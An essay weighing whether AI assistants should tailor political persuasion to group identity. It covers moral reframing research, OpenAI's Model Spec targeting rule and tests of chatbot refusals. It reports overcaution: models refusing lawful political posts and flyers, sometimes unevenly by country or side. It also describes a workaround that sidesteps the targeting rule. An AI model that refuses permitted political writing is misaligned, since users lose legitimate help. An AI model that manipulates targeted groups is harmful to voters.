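# Should AI assistants tailor political persuasion to a person's group identity?

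## What it means to tailor a political message to a group

Tailoring a political message means shaping it to fit its audience. A campaign may send retired voters a leaflet about pensions and students a leaflet about rents. A volunteer may defend the same bill differently at a union meeting than at a church supper. A group-targeted message is a political message written for people who share a trait such as party, religion, age, ethnicity or region. People ask AI assistants, chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write such messages, and the assistants can do so in seconds. Some people also ask an assistant to persuade them, and tell it their age or faith as a guide to what might work.

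People disagree about how an assistant should respond. Some think it should help, as it would with any other advocacy. Others think it should decline, and still others think it should help within limits on scale, deception and the use of personal data.

Campaigns were tailoring messages to groups long before they had software for it. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) traces the practice in American campaigns back to 1828, when Andrew Jackson's party workers went through Ohio finding out which voters favoured him and taking them to the polls. In 1948 Harry Truman sent observers ahead to each stop on his train tour to learn what worried people there. More recently, the British consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used personal data from millions of Facebook users to design political advertisements, some of them for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. This is an example of microtargeting,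 which means using data about people to decide which version of a message each person or small group receives.

Druckman calls political persuasion tailored only when someone deliberately matches the message, its source or its setting to some feature of the audience, because otherwise nearly all political persuasion would qualify. A campaign that sends every likely supporter the same reminder to vote has chosen its audience but has not tailored anything to them.

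### What a writer can match

A writer can match four things to a group: the topic, the moral values behind the argument, the language or apparent author, and the emotion the message arouses.

The simplest way to tailor a message is to choose its topic. The writer decides which of a candidate's positions each audience will hear about, and may leave the arguments unchanged. Ronald Reagan's 1980 team used private polls to find positions he shared with potential supporters, and then emphasized them. These were economic positions for high earners and social ones for born-again Christians. Campaigns clearly believe in stressing the issues a group already cares about, but Druckman found surprisingly little research on whether this persuades people.

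A message can be tailored to a group through its language, even if its content stays the same. Druckman describes an experiment in which Spanish-language advertisements for candidates raised support among bilingual people and lowered it among people who spoke only English, compared with identical advertisements in English. The second result matters because messages also reach people outside the group. A message can also be tailored through its apparent author. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health, drew attention to his Christian faith when he urged people to get vaccinated, and unvaccinated American Christians who received his message became more willing to do so. Collins really was a Christian, but an assistant can write in the voice of anyone, including someone who does not exist.

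Emotional appeals are harder to define, because almost any political message arouses some emotion. In one experiment that Druckman reviews, researchers used an algorithm to classify people as introverts or extroverts from their writing, then showed the introverts a party advertisement built on fear and the extroverts one built on enthusiasm. Campaigns have also played on the fears of whole groups. A 1988 advertisement for George H. W. Bush tried to stir up a sense of racial threat among White voters by showing Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed rape and assault while on furlough from prison in the state that Bush's opponent governed. Few people would defend that advertisement, but there is much less agreement about when an appeal to emotion becomes manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment.

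### Moral foundations theory

Much of the research on matching values starts from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues have developed since 2004. On this theory, moral judgment rests on several distinct intuitions, which everyone has to some degree and which people rank differently. Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, work with five of them:

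- care, which concerns preventing and relieving suffering
- fairness, which concerns equality and discrimination
- loyalty, which concerns putting one's own group first
- authority, which concerns respect for tradition and rank
- sanctity, which concerns protecting what is pure or sacred

Researchers measure the moral foundations with questionnaires that ask people how strongly they agree or disagree with statements such as "Loyalty to one's group is more important than individual concerns" (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*). In American surveys, liberals score higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

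In this theory, conservatives also care about suffering. A newer version splits fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people on the left put care and especially equality first in this version, while conservatives treat all six foundations, including care, as important. Both sides value proportionality.

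An advocate of same-sex marriage can argue from fairness ("Gay Americans deserve equal rights") or from loyalty ("Gay Americans are proud and patriotic Americans"). Feinberg and Willer offer the first as an appeal in liberal terms and the second as one in conservative terms. Both are examples of moral framing, which presents a political position as following from a moral value. Using the loyalty argument with conservatives is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from values that the audience holds, which may not be the values that lead the position's usual supporters to it. Reframed messages can also be written for liberals. For example, an advocate of high military spending can tell them that the armed forces give poor and minority recruits a route past discrimination. Experiments on whether reframing changes minds have had mixed results.

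People seldom appeal to their opponents' values unprompted. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which fewer than 10% of participants did so when they had to write something to persuade their opponents. In the paper's own experiment, 249 American liberals imagined running a workshop on the environment for a conservative audience and chose between two nearly identical messages, one in liberal terms and one in conservative terms. Of these participants, 73% chose the conservative message, mainly because they thought it would work better. Those who turned it down tended to care more about staying true to their own beliefs. So many people will use a reframed argument if someone gives them one, even though few would write it themselves, and an AI assistant is well placed to supply it.

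A message that matches a group's values can also lead readers to assume that its author belongs to the group. Feinberg and Willer discuss an experiment in which environmental appeals in conservative terms persuaded conservatives largely because readers thought they came from a fellow conservative. The vocabulary gave that impression without anyone having to claim it. Researchers call a message identity-matched when its values, language or apparent author fit the group it is for, and these three features can't always be separated.

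*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) pooled 89 samples with 33,804 participants, along with data from 192,870 visitors to a website run by Haidt's circle. The basic difference that moral foundations theory describes between liberals and conservatives held up, but it varied between countries and between White and Black respondents, and the website's figures looked inflated compared with the independent samples. The cause is also disputed, since some long-running survey data suggest that people choose their politics first and their moral emphases follow. For someone drafting a leaflet, this means that "conservative values" describes an average that a particular conservative may not share. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also caution that such patterns miss much of the variety in how people within one ideology reason.

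### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers test whether a message changes minds by comparing groups, because nobody can observe what a person who received the message would have thought without it. They randomly assign participants to receive the message or to join a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so any later difference in opinion that is too large to be due to chance must come from the message.

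*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) contains a typical example. The researchers recruited people online in November 2025 and gave each of them one of two issues, a $15 federal minimum wage or cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some participants watched an unrelated video. The others had a text conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue against the view they had just stated. Everyone reported their attitudes immediately afterward, so this measurement cannot show whether any change lasted.

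In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group, a quarter of the participants, chatted with the bot about travel while the rest discussed policy. Half of the study's topics concerned AI chatbots, and the researchers worried that merely talking to one might shift people's views of chatbots. If the control group had talked to no one, the researchers could not have told that effect from persuasion.

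The result is usually a percentage-point effect, which is the difference in average support, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who saw a message and people who did not. If support for a bill averages 50 in the control group and 54 among people who read an article in its favour, the effect is four percentage points. Everyone may have moved by four points, or one reader in ten may have moved by forty, so the effect does not show that the article won over 4% of voters. A reader who goes from 20 to 24 still opposes the bill. The scale is also partly a matter of convention. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* converts shifts of roughly 0.05 to 0.08 of a unit on an attitude scale into effects of 2.5 to 4 percentage points by treating two units as the full 100 points.

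Changing people's attitudes is also different from changing their behaviour. Earlier experiments had found that conversations with AI could shift attitudes by ten points or more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether behaviour changed along with attitudes, measuring the opinions people expressed separately from actions such as giving away a bonus payment.

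The gain from tailoring is the attitude change that a tailored message produces beyond that of a good general message on the same issue. Comparing a tailored message only with no message cannot measure this gain, because a good general message persuades people too. If the general message moves people by five points and the tailored one by six, the gain is one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* used a design that can isolate this gain. Besides a control group, the study had one group read the best untailored message, another read messages that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had tailored to their real characteristics, and another read messages that it had tailored to the wrong characteristics. If the wrongly tailored messages persuade as well as the correctly tailored ones, then matching messages to readers' characteristics does not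 make them more persuasive.

### Two kinds of polarisation

A common worry is that tailored messages increase issue polarisation or affective polarisation. Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' opinions on a policy. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties.

Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, explain how researchers usually measure the dislike. Survey respondents rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the opposing party's score from that of the respondent's own party. The average gap grew from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016 because Americans felt colder towards the opposing party, while feeling no warmer towards their own.

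Pollsters also ask people how they would feel if their child married a supporter of the other party. In 1960, only 4–5% of Americans said it would upset them. By 2010, a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said so. Some of this may be distaste for politics in general, because objections fall sharply when people are told that the future in-law has little interest in politics.

Iyengar and colleagues stress that dislike can grow while disagreement shrinks. A tailored message could easily have this effect. An article that wins conservatives over to a climate bill by mocking city liberals brings the two sides closer on climate policy but may leave them liking each other less. Researchers have not always distinguished dislike from disagreement. *Development and Validation of the Affective Polarization Scale* reports that two-thirds of studies of polarisation do not define the term, so when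 a study finds that a message "polarises", readers need to check which of the two it means.

### Six sample requests

Arguments about tailoring tend to go wrong when one person is thinking of a family letter and another of a national campaign. Six requests cover most of the range. In each, the user is the person who types the request, and the audience is whoever the message is meant to persuade. The assistant hears only from the person who wants to persuade in all but the last request, where the audience also takes part in the conversation.

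1. A campaigner for a climate bill wants an op-ed addressed to conservatives, with a case built on stewardship of the land and on self-reliance. The campaigner is the user. The audience is the conservative readership of a newspaper, though anyone can read the piece, and opponents of the bill can answer it in print.

2. Someone wants to persuade a devout aunt to support admitting more refugees, and asks for a letter that speaks to her faith. Here the user is a member of her family and the audience is one woman. The user has known her for decades, while the assistant has only the user's description.

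3. A campaign worker pastes in a list of forty demographic segments and asks for forty versions of a text message, one for each. The user acts for an organisation. There are forty audiences, and people in each see their own version and probably none of the others. If the campaign uses data to decide which phone gets which text, this is microtargeting.

4. A local party organiser asks for a leaflet that plays on older homeowners' fears about what will happen to their streets if the other side wins. The organiser is the user and the homeowners are the audience. What singles them out is that they are easy to frighten on this subject.

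5. An opponent of a carbon tax asks for a first-person post by a dairy farmer explaining why the tax would ruin him. The user is not a farmer, and this farmer does not exist. The audience is real farmers, who will take the author for one of their own. Every argument in the post might be sound and the byline would still be false.

6. A user writes that they are 67, Baptist and Republican, and asks the assistant to change their mind about immigration. User and audience are the same person. They chose the subject, supplied the personal details themselves, know that a machine is writing, and can argue back.

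## The case for helping as with any other advocacy

On the permissive view, an assistant should treat a request for a group-targeted message like a request for a wedding speech or a grant application. It should write the best honest version it can, whichever side is asking. Supporters think the sender is responsible for the message and the audience can judge it, so an AI company should have little say in which lawful arguments its customers get help making. They can hold this view even if they don't think political persuasion usually does much good.

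### Choosing reasons for an audience

Most political positions have several reasons behind them, and in a short letter it makes sense to choose the ones the reader cares about. Suppose a climate campaigner believes that warming will hurt poor countries and also that solar panels make households self-reliant. The campaigner can lead with self-reliance in a conservative newspaper without lying. If that is acceptable when the campaigner writes alone or with help from a friend who writes well, it is hard to see why it would be wrong with help from an AI assistant.

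At least one developer accepts that helping to create campaign content is legitimate. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave its Claude models 600 election-related prompts. Half were harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and half were legitimate requests that the models should fulfil, such as creating campaign content.

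The comparison with a helpful friend shows that tailoring is not wrong in itself. The comparison works less well for a campaign that wants forty versions of a text message within a few hours, because no friend could write that many so quickly.

### Arguing from premises one does not share

The climate campaigner believes both reasons, but when an atheist writes to a devout aunt about refugees, the argument that might move her rests on a faith the writer lacks. Here the permissive view can draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) asked how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality can justify laws to one another. His main answer was public reason, which means arguing from political values that all citizens could reasonably accept as free and equal people, whatever their faith.

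Rawls also described what he called reasoning from conjecture. The speaker works out what another person's basic beliefs probably are, then tries to show that they are compatible with a conclusion the person has been resisting. In his example, which concerns religious toleration, a believer may accept a constitution that protects rival faiths by regarding its rules as the limits God sets on human liberty. A secular citizen can suggest this as a reason the believer could assert, without asserting it themselves.

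Arguing from a listener's own beliefs can be a form of respect, because the speaker has to learn what those beliefs are and take them seriously. The listener can then judge the argument by their own standards and object if the speaker has misread them. Someone who only repeats reasons the listener rejects shows less respect, because they are asking for agreement without offering a reason the listener accepts.

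Rawls required people who reason from conjecture to explain their intentions openly and to say that they do not hold the premises they are arguing from (quoted in Badano and Nuti, 2019). Badano and Nuti's paper, *The limits of conjecture*, also describes the work of Andrew March, a non-Muslim scholar who argues from Islamic law that Muslims can be loyal citizens of liberal states. March adds that speakers must sincerely believe their reading of the other person's doctrine is plausible. *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), by the legal scholar Micah Schwartzman, defends the practice against the charges that it is insincere, that it is a kind of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a tradition.

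Scholars have debated the charge of insincerity. Matthew Clayton and David Stevens imagine a politician addressing a man who wants the law to enforce his religion. Telling him that his religion is false would alienate other believers who support democracy, while telling him that it is true but that he has misunderstood it would alienate people who don't share it. The politician could argue conditionally ("if you accept this faith, you should accept this law"), but listeners may suspect the politician of searching scripture to support a conclusion already reached. Clayton and Stevens would therefore leave it to fellow believers to answer the man.

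Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, replies that nearly everyone enters a political discussion with a view, and that it is wrong to hide that view. His example is a speech that Bernie Sanders, a secular Jewish senator, gave in 2015 to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian university. Sanders quoted Matthew and Amos to argue that Christians should find extreme inequality intolerable. He also told the audience that he was not a theologian or an expert on the Bible. Some students welcomed his candour and a few became supporters, though most kept their conservative views. Wong admits that speakers who say they are outsiders may persuade fewer people.

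Rawls had a narrower purpose than Sanders. He wanted to show people that their beliefs were compatible with constitutional democracy, not to win votes on taxes or tuition fees. The reasons for respect seem to apply to ordinary policy disputes too, but so do the practical doubts. Discussing efforts to stop Muslim citizens from being drawn into extremism, Badano and Nuti argue that few people can reason well from inside someone else's tradition, and that most people hold nothing like a worked-out doctrine to reason from.

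An assistant eases the first of these problems, since it can produce relevant verses and a history of their interpretation in seconds. But it also makes March's condition harder to meet. A user who has never opened a Bible cannot tell a natural reading from a strained one, and so cannot sincerely vouch for either. An assistant helping with the aunt's letter should therefore tell the user when many in her church would dispute a reading.

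### Whether the writer has to believe the argument

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla found in their workshop experiment that ordinary people are also drawn to the insincerity objection. In 2022 they recruited liberals online and kept only those who were concerned about the environment. The message framed in liberal terms was about care, poor communities and greedy corporations, and the one framed in conservative terms was about loyalty and pride in America. The researchers varied the order of the messages, which did not affect participants' choice between them.

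After choosing, participants rated their reasons on seven-point scales. The odds of choosing the liberal message rose by about 53% with each extra point for wanting to stay true to their own values, and fell by about 39% with each extra point for expecting their message to work. The 73% who chose the conservative message felt slightly less positive about it than about the one they turned down, averaging 3.09 against 3.27 on a five-point scale of feelings such as sincerity and contentment. Their ratings for feelings such as dishonesty were close to the bottom of the scale for both messages.

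Participants' written comments are more revealing than the averages. One person who chose the conservative message said that if they truly cared about the environment, what mattered was convincing people. Another was not conservative but also believed the conservative reasons. A third chose it because they thought conservatives do not care about the poor and would respond to nothing else. One who refused thought the conservative message might work better in some places but found it "too disingenuous". The same message can come from someone who respects its readers or someone who despises them. Speaking in an audience's terms therefore does not by itself show respect, which is why Rawls's conditions matter.

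The choice was hypothetical and the audience imaginary, so the 73% may overstate what liberals would do with a real audience. Conservatives may be more willing to reframe. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla report an earlier exploratory study by Feinberg and Willer in which 64% of 171 liberals and 85% of 105 conservatives judged a reframed text more persuasive to the other side. Of those, 80% of the liberals and 94% of the conservatives said they would present it, which is about half of all the liberals and four-fifths of all the conservatives in the study.

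The objection is too broad, because appealing to a reader's beliefs is different from pretending to share them. An atheist can write to his aunt, "Your church has taught for centuries that we should welcome the stranger, and I think that applies here." He is offering a reason he thinks is sound for her, and she can check it against her own faith and reject it if he has got it wrong. If he instead writes, "As a fellow Christian, I have prayed about this," he is feigning a belief, and she may trust his judgment because of something untrue about him. The objection applies to the second letter but not the first. It also applies to a letter whose scriptural argument he thinks is bad by her standards, because he is counting on her not to notice.

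It is harder to judge an author who says nothing about their own politics. Conservative vocabulary alone can make readers think the author is conservative. Rawls's standard would require the author to correct that impression, but ordinary political practice does not. Requiring authors to state their ideology in every opinion piece seems too strict, since readers know they are reading advocacy and can look up the author. However, an author who stays silent loses part of the defence from respect and has to rely more on the right to speak.

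Someone with a bad motive may also offer a respectable argument. *Motive Matters* considers a person who opposes affirmative action only out of dislike for Black people, and concludes that this person is not reasoning as Rawls asks citizens to. That seems right about the person, but a defender of the permissive view can accept it and still hold that an audience can weigh the argument on its merits. An assistant also rarely knows why someone wants a leaflet, so it would have to guess at motives to refuse on this ground.

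### Refusals as limits on lawful speech

The free-expression argument is that people have a right to make lawful political arguments, including unpopular ones, whether or not they are sincere. More and more people use AI to write, so if the main assistants decline to help with a type of argument, they make it harder to express, under rules that no legislature has passed. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, has published a version of this argument, warning that blocking speech before it is created could turn AI into a tool of censorship.

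The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, proposes that companies adopt the standard for restricting speech in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A restriction should appear in a clear public rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and go no further than that aim requires. The think tank acknowledges that the treaty legally binds states but not companies, and accepts that companies need safeguards against uses such as inciting violence.

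In August and September 2025, the think tank gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts, 24 asking for the arguments behind a position and 40 asking for a Facebook post promoting one. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the arguments every time, but GPT-5 wrote only 68% of the posts and Claude 58%. Only xAI's Grok 4 fulfilled every request. DeepSeek's model fulfilled about 80% of each kind. The figures had risen since a smaller test in February 2024, when Anthropic's model wrote none of the posts and Google's wrote a third. In 2025, Google's wrote 85%.

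Refusals do more damage if they affect only one side of an issue. In the 2024 test quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. Anecdotal evidence from the test also suggested that they were often willing to argue one side but not the other.

A larger study found a different kind of unequal treatment. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people may freely criticise the authorities, such as Chile and Japan, and 34% of requests about places that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The researchers sent every request from Australia,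 where none of the laws restricting such criticism apply.

Some models refused to write a flyer, stating a policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing in this part of the test, and GPT-5.2 refused about as often for both sets of places, so the gap between them was avoidable. Most models refused flyers more often than poems.

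Companies have since replaced many of these models, and neither study tested requests for messages aimed at a group. In both, however, models were warier of material someone might use in a campaign than of the same opinions in another form, and a group-targeted message is that kind of material. The 2025 results also limit the complaint, because a user who could not get a Facebook post from GPT-5 could still get the arguments and write the post alone. The refusal took away help with the writing, which some people need much more than others.

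### People who cannot hire a consultant

A national campaign can pay consultants who know how a bus route plan will sound to retired Catholics, but a tenants' association with six members can't. If AI assistants decline to tailor messages, the campaign will still have its consultants, while the association will send everyone the same clumsy leaflet. On this argument, refusing takes away the cheap alternative and leaves tailored persuasion to groups that can pay for it.

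The research on reframing gives this case some support, since it suggests that difficulty writing a reframed argument holds many people back more than unwillingness to use one. Consultants sell such arguments, and an assistant can draft them for a volunteer who writes badly or is working in a second language.

But the national campaign can easily get this help too, and it has the staff and mailing lists to use far more of it. Whether the association gains ground depends on who uses the help and how, which neither the refusal tests nor the reframing experiments measured. The argument is strongest for a single leaflet or letter, where the help supplies a skill the writer lacks, and weaker for anything that requires a large list of phone numbers.

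### What the permissive view would do with the six requests

The op-ed for conservatives is an easy case. The assistant writes it, and would also write one for the bill's opponents in terms that appeal to liberals. The op-ed's claims about stewardship and self-reliance should be ones the campaigner believes, and it should say "as a lifelong conservative" only if the campaigner is one. Rawls would not object, since he did not apply the demands of public reason to the media or to the life of churches and associations.

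The assistant helps with the letter to the aunt on the terms already described. It can draw on her faith as fully as the user likes, as long as it doesn't attribute to the user a faith they don't have.

A consistent defender of this view would let the assistant help with the forty text messages, provided they are all true and compatible with one another. A campaign that promises rent control to tenants and tells landlords it will never happen is lying to one group. Rawls supports this view less than his remarks on conjecture suggest. He thought candidates and the people who run their campaigns had a moral duty to follow public reason when discussing fundamental questions such as basic rights. He opposed making this a legal duty. He also wrote that giving each group a separate justification does not amount to a public justification. A campaign that followed public reason could still send forty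 texts, but it would also have to justify its position with reasons it could offer to everyone.

On the permissive view, whether an assistant should help with the leaflet for older homeowners depends on what the leaflet would tell them. If the other side's housing plan would allow six-storey blocks on their street, the leaflet may say so vividly, because people are entitled to be alarmed by facts. The assistant would refuse to invent crime figures, threaten people who vote the wrong way, or incite hostility against whoever might move in. These limits would not have ruled out the Willie Horton advertisement, which used a real crime to stir up racial fear. Some defenders of the view would still refuse to help with such an advertisement, but they would need a reason other than lies, threats or incitement.

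The dairy farmer's post is the one request most defenders would refuse as it stands. Readers would trust the post because they thought the farmer was real. Even xAI, whose model accepted every prompt in the 2025 test, tells users not to mislead people about the nature and source of the model's output. Anthropic forbids deceptive political campaigns and fake digital content meant to influence politics, and tests whether its models resist requests to run influence operations with fake personas. The free-expression argument does not settle the matter on its own, because the human-rights standard that The Future of Free Speech applies does not allow a ban on speech merely for being false. The objection to the post is the same as the objection to the aunt's second letter, that it is deceptive to seek trust by feigning an identity. The assistant can still help the user write under their own name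 about what the tax would do to dairy farms, or help a real farmer who opposes the tax explain why.

If the 67-year-old Baptist Republican asks an assistant to change their mind, it should make a serious attempt. The assistant itself is doing the persuading, and it can meet Rawls's conditions almost exactly. It can say that it is not a Baptist, argue from premises a Baptist might accept, and ask which of them this person accepts, since they may disagree with most other Baptists.

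## The case for declining to target groups

On the restrictive view, an assistant should not write political messages aimed at a particular person or group, even if it will write persuasive ones for a general audience. The fullest written statement of this view is a rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, the rule's title is "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views". OpenAI rewrote the Spec a year later, so this wording may no longer be in force.

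### What the 2025 rule forbade and allowed

The rule barred the assistant from giving advice, instructions or content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups. OpenAI's three examples of forbidden requests were asking how to turn Indian voters against their government, asking for a campaign advertisement that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party, and asking for a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. The rule applied regardless of the topic, politician or party.

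OpenAI still allowed the assistant to write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, provided the content did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. In the first of four worked examples, a user asks for a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election, and the assistant writes it. A user could therefore get a one-sided case for a candidate without specifying an audience.

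In two other examples, the assistant declines and offers an alternative. One user wants a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and the assistant offers a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him. Another wants social media posts that stir up anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 by dwelling on their economic anxieties, and the assistant offers posts about personal finance and the British economy for a broad audience.

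The remaining example is harder. A 41-year-old father of two girls, who is interested in how AI will shape his country, is thinking of voting for Candidate X. He wants to test his beliefs and asks the assistant to change his view. In OpenAI's preferred answer, the assistant tells him it can't engage in tailored political persuasion. It then gives him information about AI policy and issues that might interest a parent, followed by the arguments Candidate Y's supporters generally make against Candidate X.

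OpenAI marked two other answers to the father as wrong. One was a flat refusal, which it considered unhelpful. The other went straight into why Candidate X would be terrible for AI policy. OpenAI rejected that answer because anyone could then get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

Even the preferred answer is partly tailored, because the assistant chooses topics based on what the father has said about himself. The only thing it does not do is use those details to argue about his vote, and he can easily put that argument together from what it tells him.

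OpenAI gave the rule "root" authority, the highest level in the Spec, so neither users nor the developers who build products on its models could switch it off. The company wrote that it imposed root rules only where it believed everyone who used its models needed them. Most of these rules concerned catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking or attempts to undermine the Spec's order of authority, and a leaflet for pensioners involves none of these. The rule more likely rests on a commitment at the start of the Spec, where OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

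The rule seems to have had an exception for text that users had written themselves. OpenAI placed the rule among those on restricted content, and it allowed the assistant to translate, paraphrase or correct restricted content that a user supplied. OpenAI reasoned that someone who already has a text can do little extra harm with a tidier version. A volunteer could therefore probably have had the grammar corrected in a letter to Catholic pensioners, but only if they could write the draft themselves.

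In a note beside the rule, OpenAI said it was being cautious because its models were becoming more persuasive. It added that it was looking for ways to let the models engage with more political content. Its separate usage policies also prohibited political campaigning.

### How the rule developed

The rule is older than the October 2025 text. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz listed it among the fixed rules of the Spec's second version, which OpenAI published in February 2025. OpenAI stressed when announcing that version that no idea was off limits for discussion unless the model would cause significant harm. The rule is consistent with this, since users could still ask for arguments for any position as long as they didn't ask to have them shaped for a chosen group.

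Two months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through its model guidelines and usage restrictions (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, the rule in the Spec became more important, because OpenAI had fewer other safeguards against political persuasion.

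OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) asked over 1,000 people in 19 countries how the company's models should behave. Participants did not read the Spec. Each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of a model instructed to apply the Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around the limits of speech, including political content.

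The 80% figure is an average over many topics, and disagreement was more common on political ones, so it does not show that the public approved of the rule on political targeting. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model doing the ranking had been trained on data about human preferences, which may have brought its answers closer to the participants'.

OpenAI divided the proposals from the exercise into clarifications, where people wanted what the Spec already intended but its wording was unclear, and changes of principle. It was more reluctant to change principles, especially those with high authority. It pointed out that participants had judged single answers and had not necessarily considered wider effects such as "scaled targeted political persuasion". Its reviewers also considered whether looser rules could enable mass manipulation.

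The resulting changes appeared in the version of 12 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified some language in "Stay in bounds", the chapter that contains the political rule, and made other improvements based on public input. The notes list no change to the political rule itself in that version or in the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026.

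The largest revision came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most rules remained defaults that users and developers could change, with firm limits only where people needed protection. The model could also take a side when a user asked it to.

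It is unconfirmed whether the rule on political targeting survived this revision, or in what words, but there are reasons to expect that it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the opening commitments unchanged, which would include the one on manipulation. He also found the order of authority fundamentally the same and the two documents similar in philosophy and in practice. But OpenAI could have kept the commitment on manipulation and still narrowed the targeting rule or made it a default. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did move another root rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, to a level that users can override.

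OpenAI's new emphasis on human agency could support either tailoring messages to groups or declining to. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Helping a campaigner write to conservatives lets the campaigner do more for a cause, but a conservative who is manipulated by the message has less control over their own choice.

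### Why an assistant is unlike a speechwriter

The general argument for the restrictive view starts from scale. A speechwriter who agrees to write for a church audience knows who is paying, can walk away from a client who lies, and writes only so many speeches a year. A company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users cannot decide client by client. If the assistant will write a message for an honest volunteer, it will write it for anyone who types the same words. The company therefore has to consider what would happen if it granted every such request, even when each one looks harmless. OpenAI made this point when it noted that its survey participants had judged answers one at a time.

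Scale does not settle whether an assistant should decline, however. If one request in a thousand came from someone who wants to deceive or frighten people, ten million requests would include ten thousand bad ones and 9,990,000 from people who would lose legitimate help if the assistant declined. Defenders of the restrictive view need a reason to think that the bad requests do more harm than the others do good.

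OpenAI's stated reason, that models are becoming more persuasive, does not quite justify a special rule for targeted messages. A more persuasive model also writes a more persuasive speech for Candidate X, which the rule allowed. Growing persuasive ability justifies a special rule only if targeting makes persuasion more effective or more harmful. If tailoring adds little to a good general message, the rule prevents little harm, though users also lose little.

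A better reason to decline is that targeted messages are harder to answer. A speech for the whole electorate reaches people who disagree with it and can point out its mistakes, while a text message written for one group may reach nobody who would object. The writer of a general message also has to give reasons they can defend to everyone, which is close to what Rawls wanted from candidates discussing fundamental questions. This argument is strong against private messages sent to many separate groups, but it has little force against an op-ed for conservatives, because anyone can read it.

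The other argument for declining is that a bright line, a simple rule that leaves little to judgment, is easier to apply than an assessment of someone's intentions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what the user will do with its answer. Explicit rules make the assistant treat similar requests alike and help people predict what it will do. Asking users about their motives would not help much, since a manipulator can lie. In its 2025 rule on illicit behaviour, OpenAI told the assistant never to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse.

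A ban on targeting groups also means the company doesn't have to judge which causes deserve help, because the ban applies equally, at least in principle, to a letter for abortion bans and a letter against them. OpenAI wrote that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments at a very broad level.

But the line between targeting a group and addressing a broad audience is not always clear. OpenAI's own examples of groups that the assistant must not target include Indian voters, who make up the largest electorate in the world. The speech for Candidate X is also for an electorate, yet it counts as content for a broad audience. The main difference is that the request about Indian voters names its audience. A campaigner who knows this can ask for a case for a climate bill based on stewardship and self-reliance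 without mentioning conservatives. This workaround takes some skill and would be tedious to repeat forty times, so the rule still makes targeting harder. Models have also not followed the rule reliably. *SpecEval* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation than its average of 79% across the Spec.

### Targeting and manipulation

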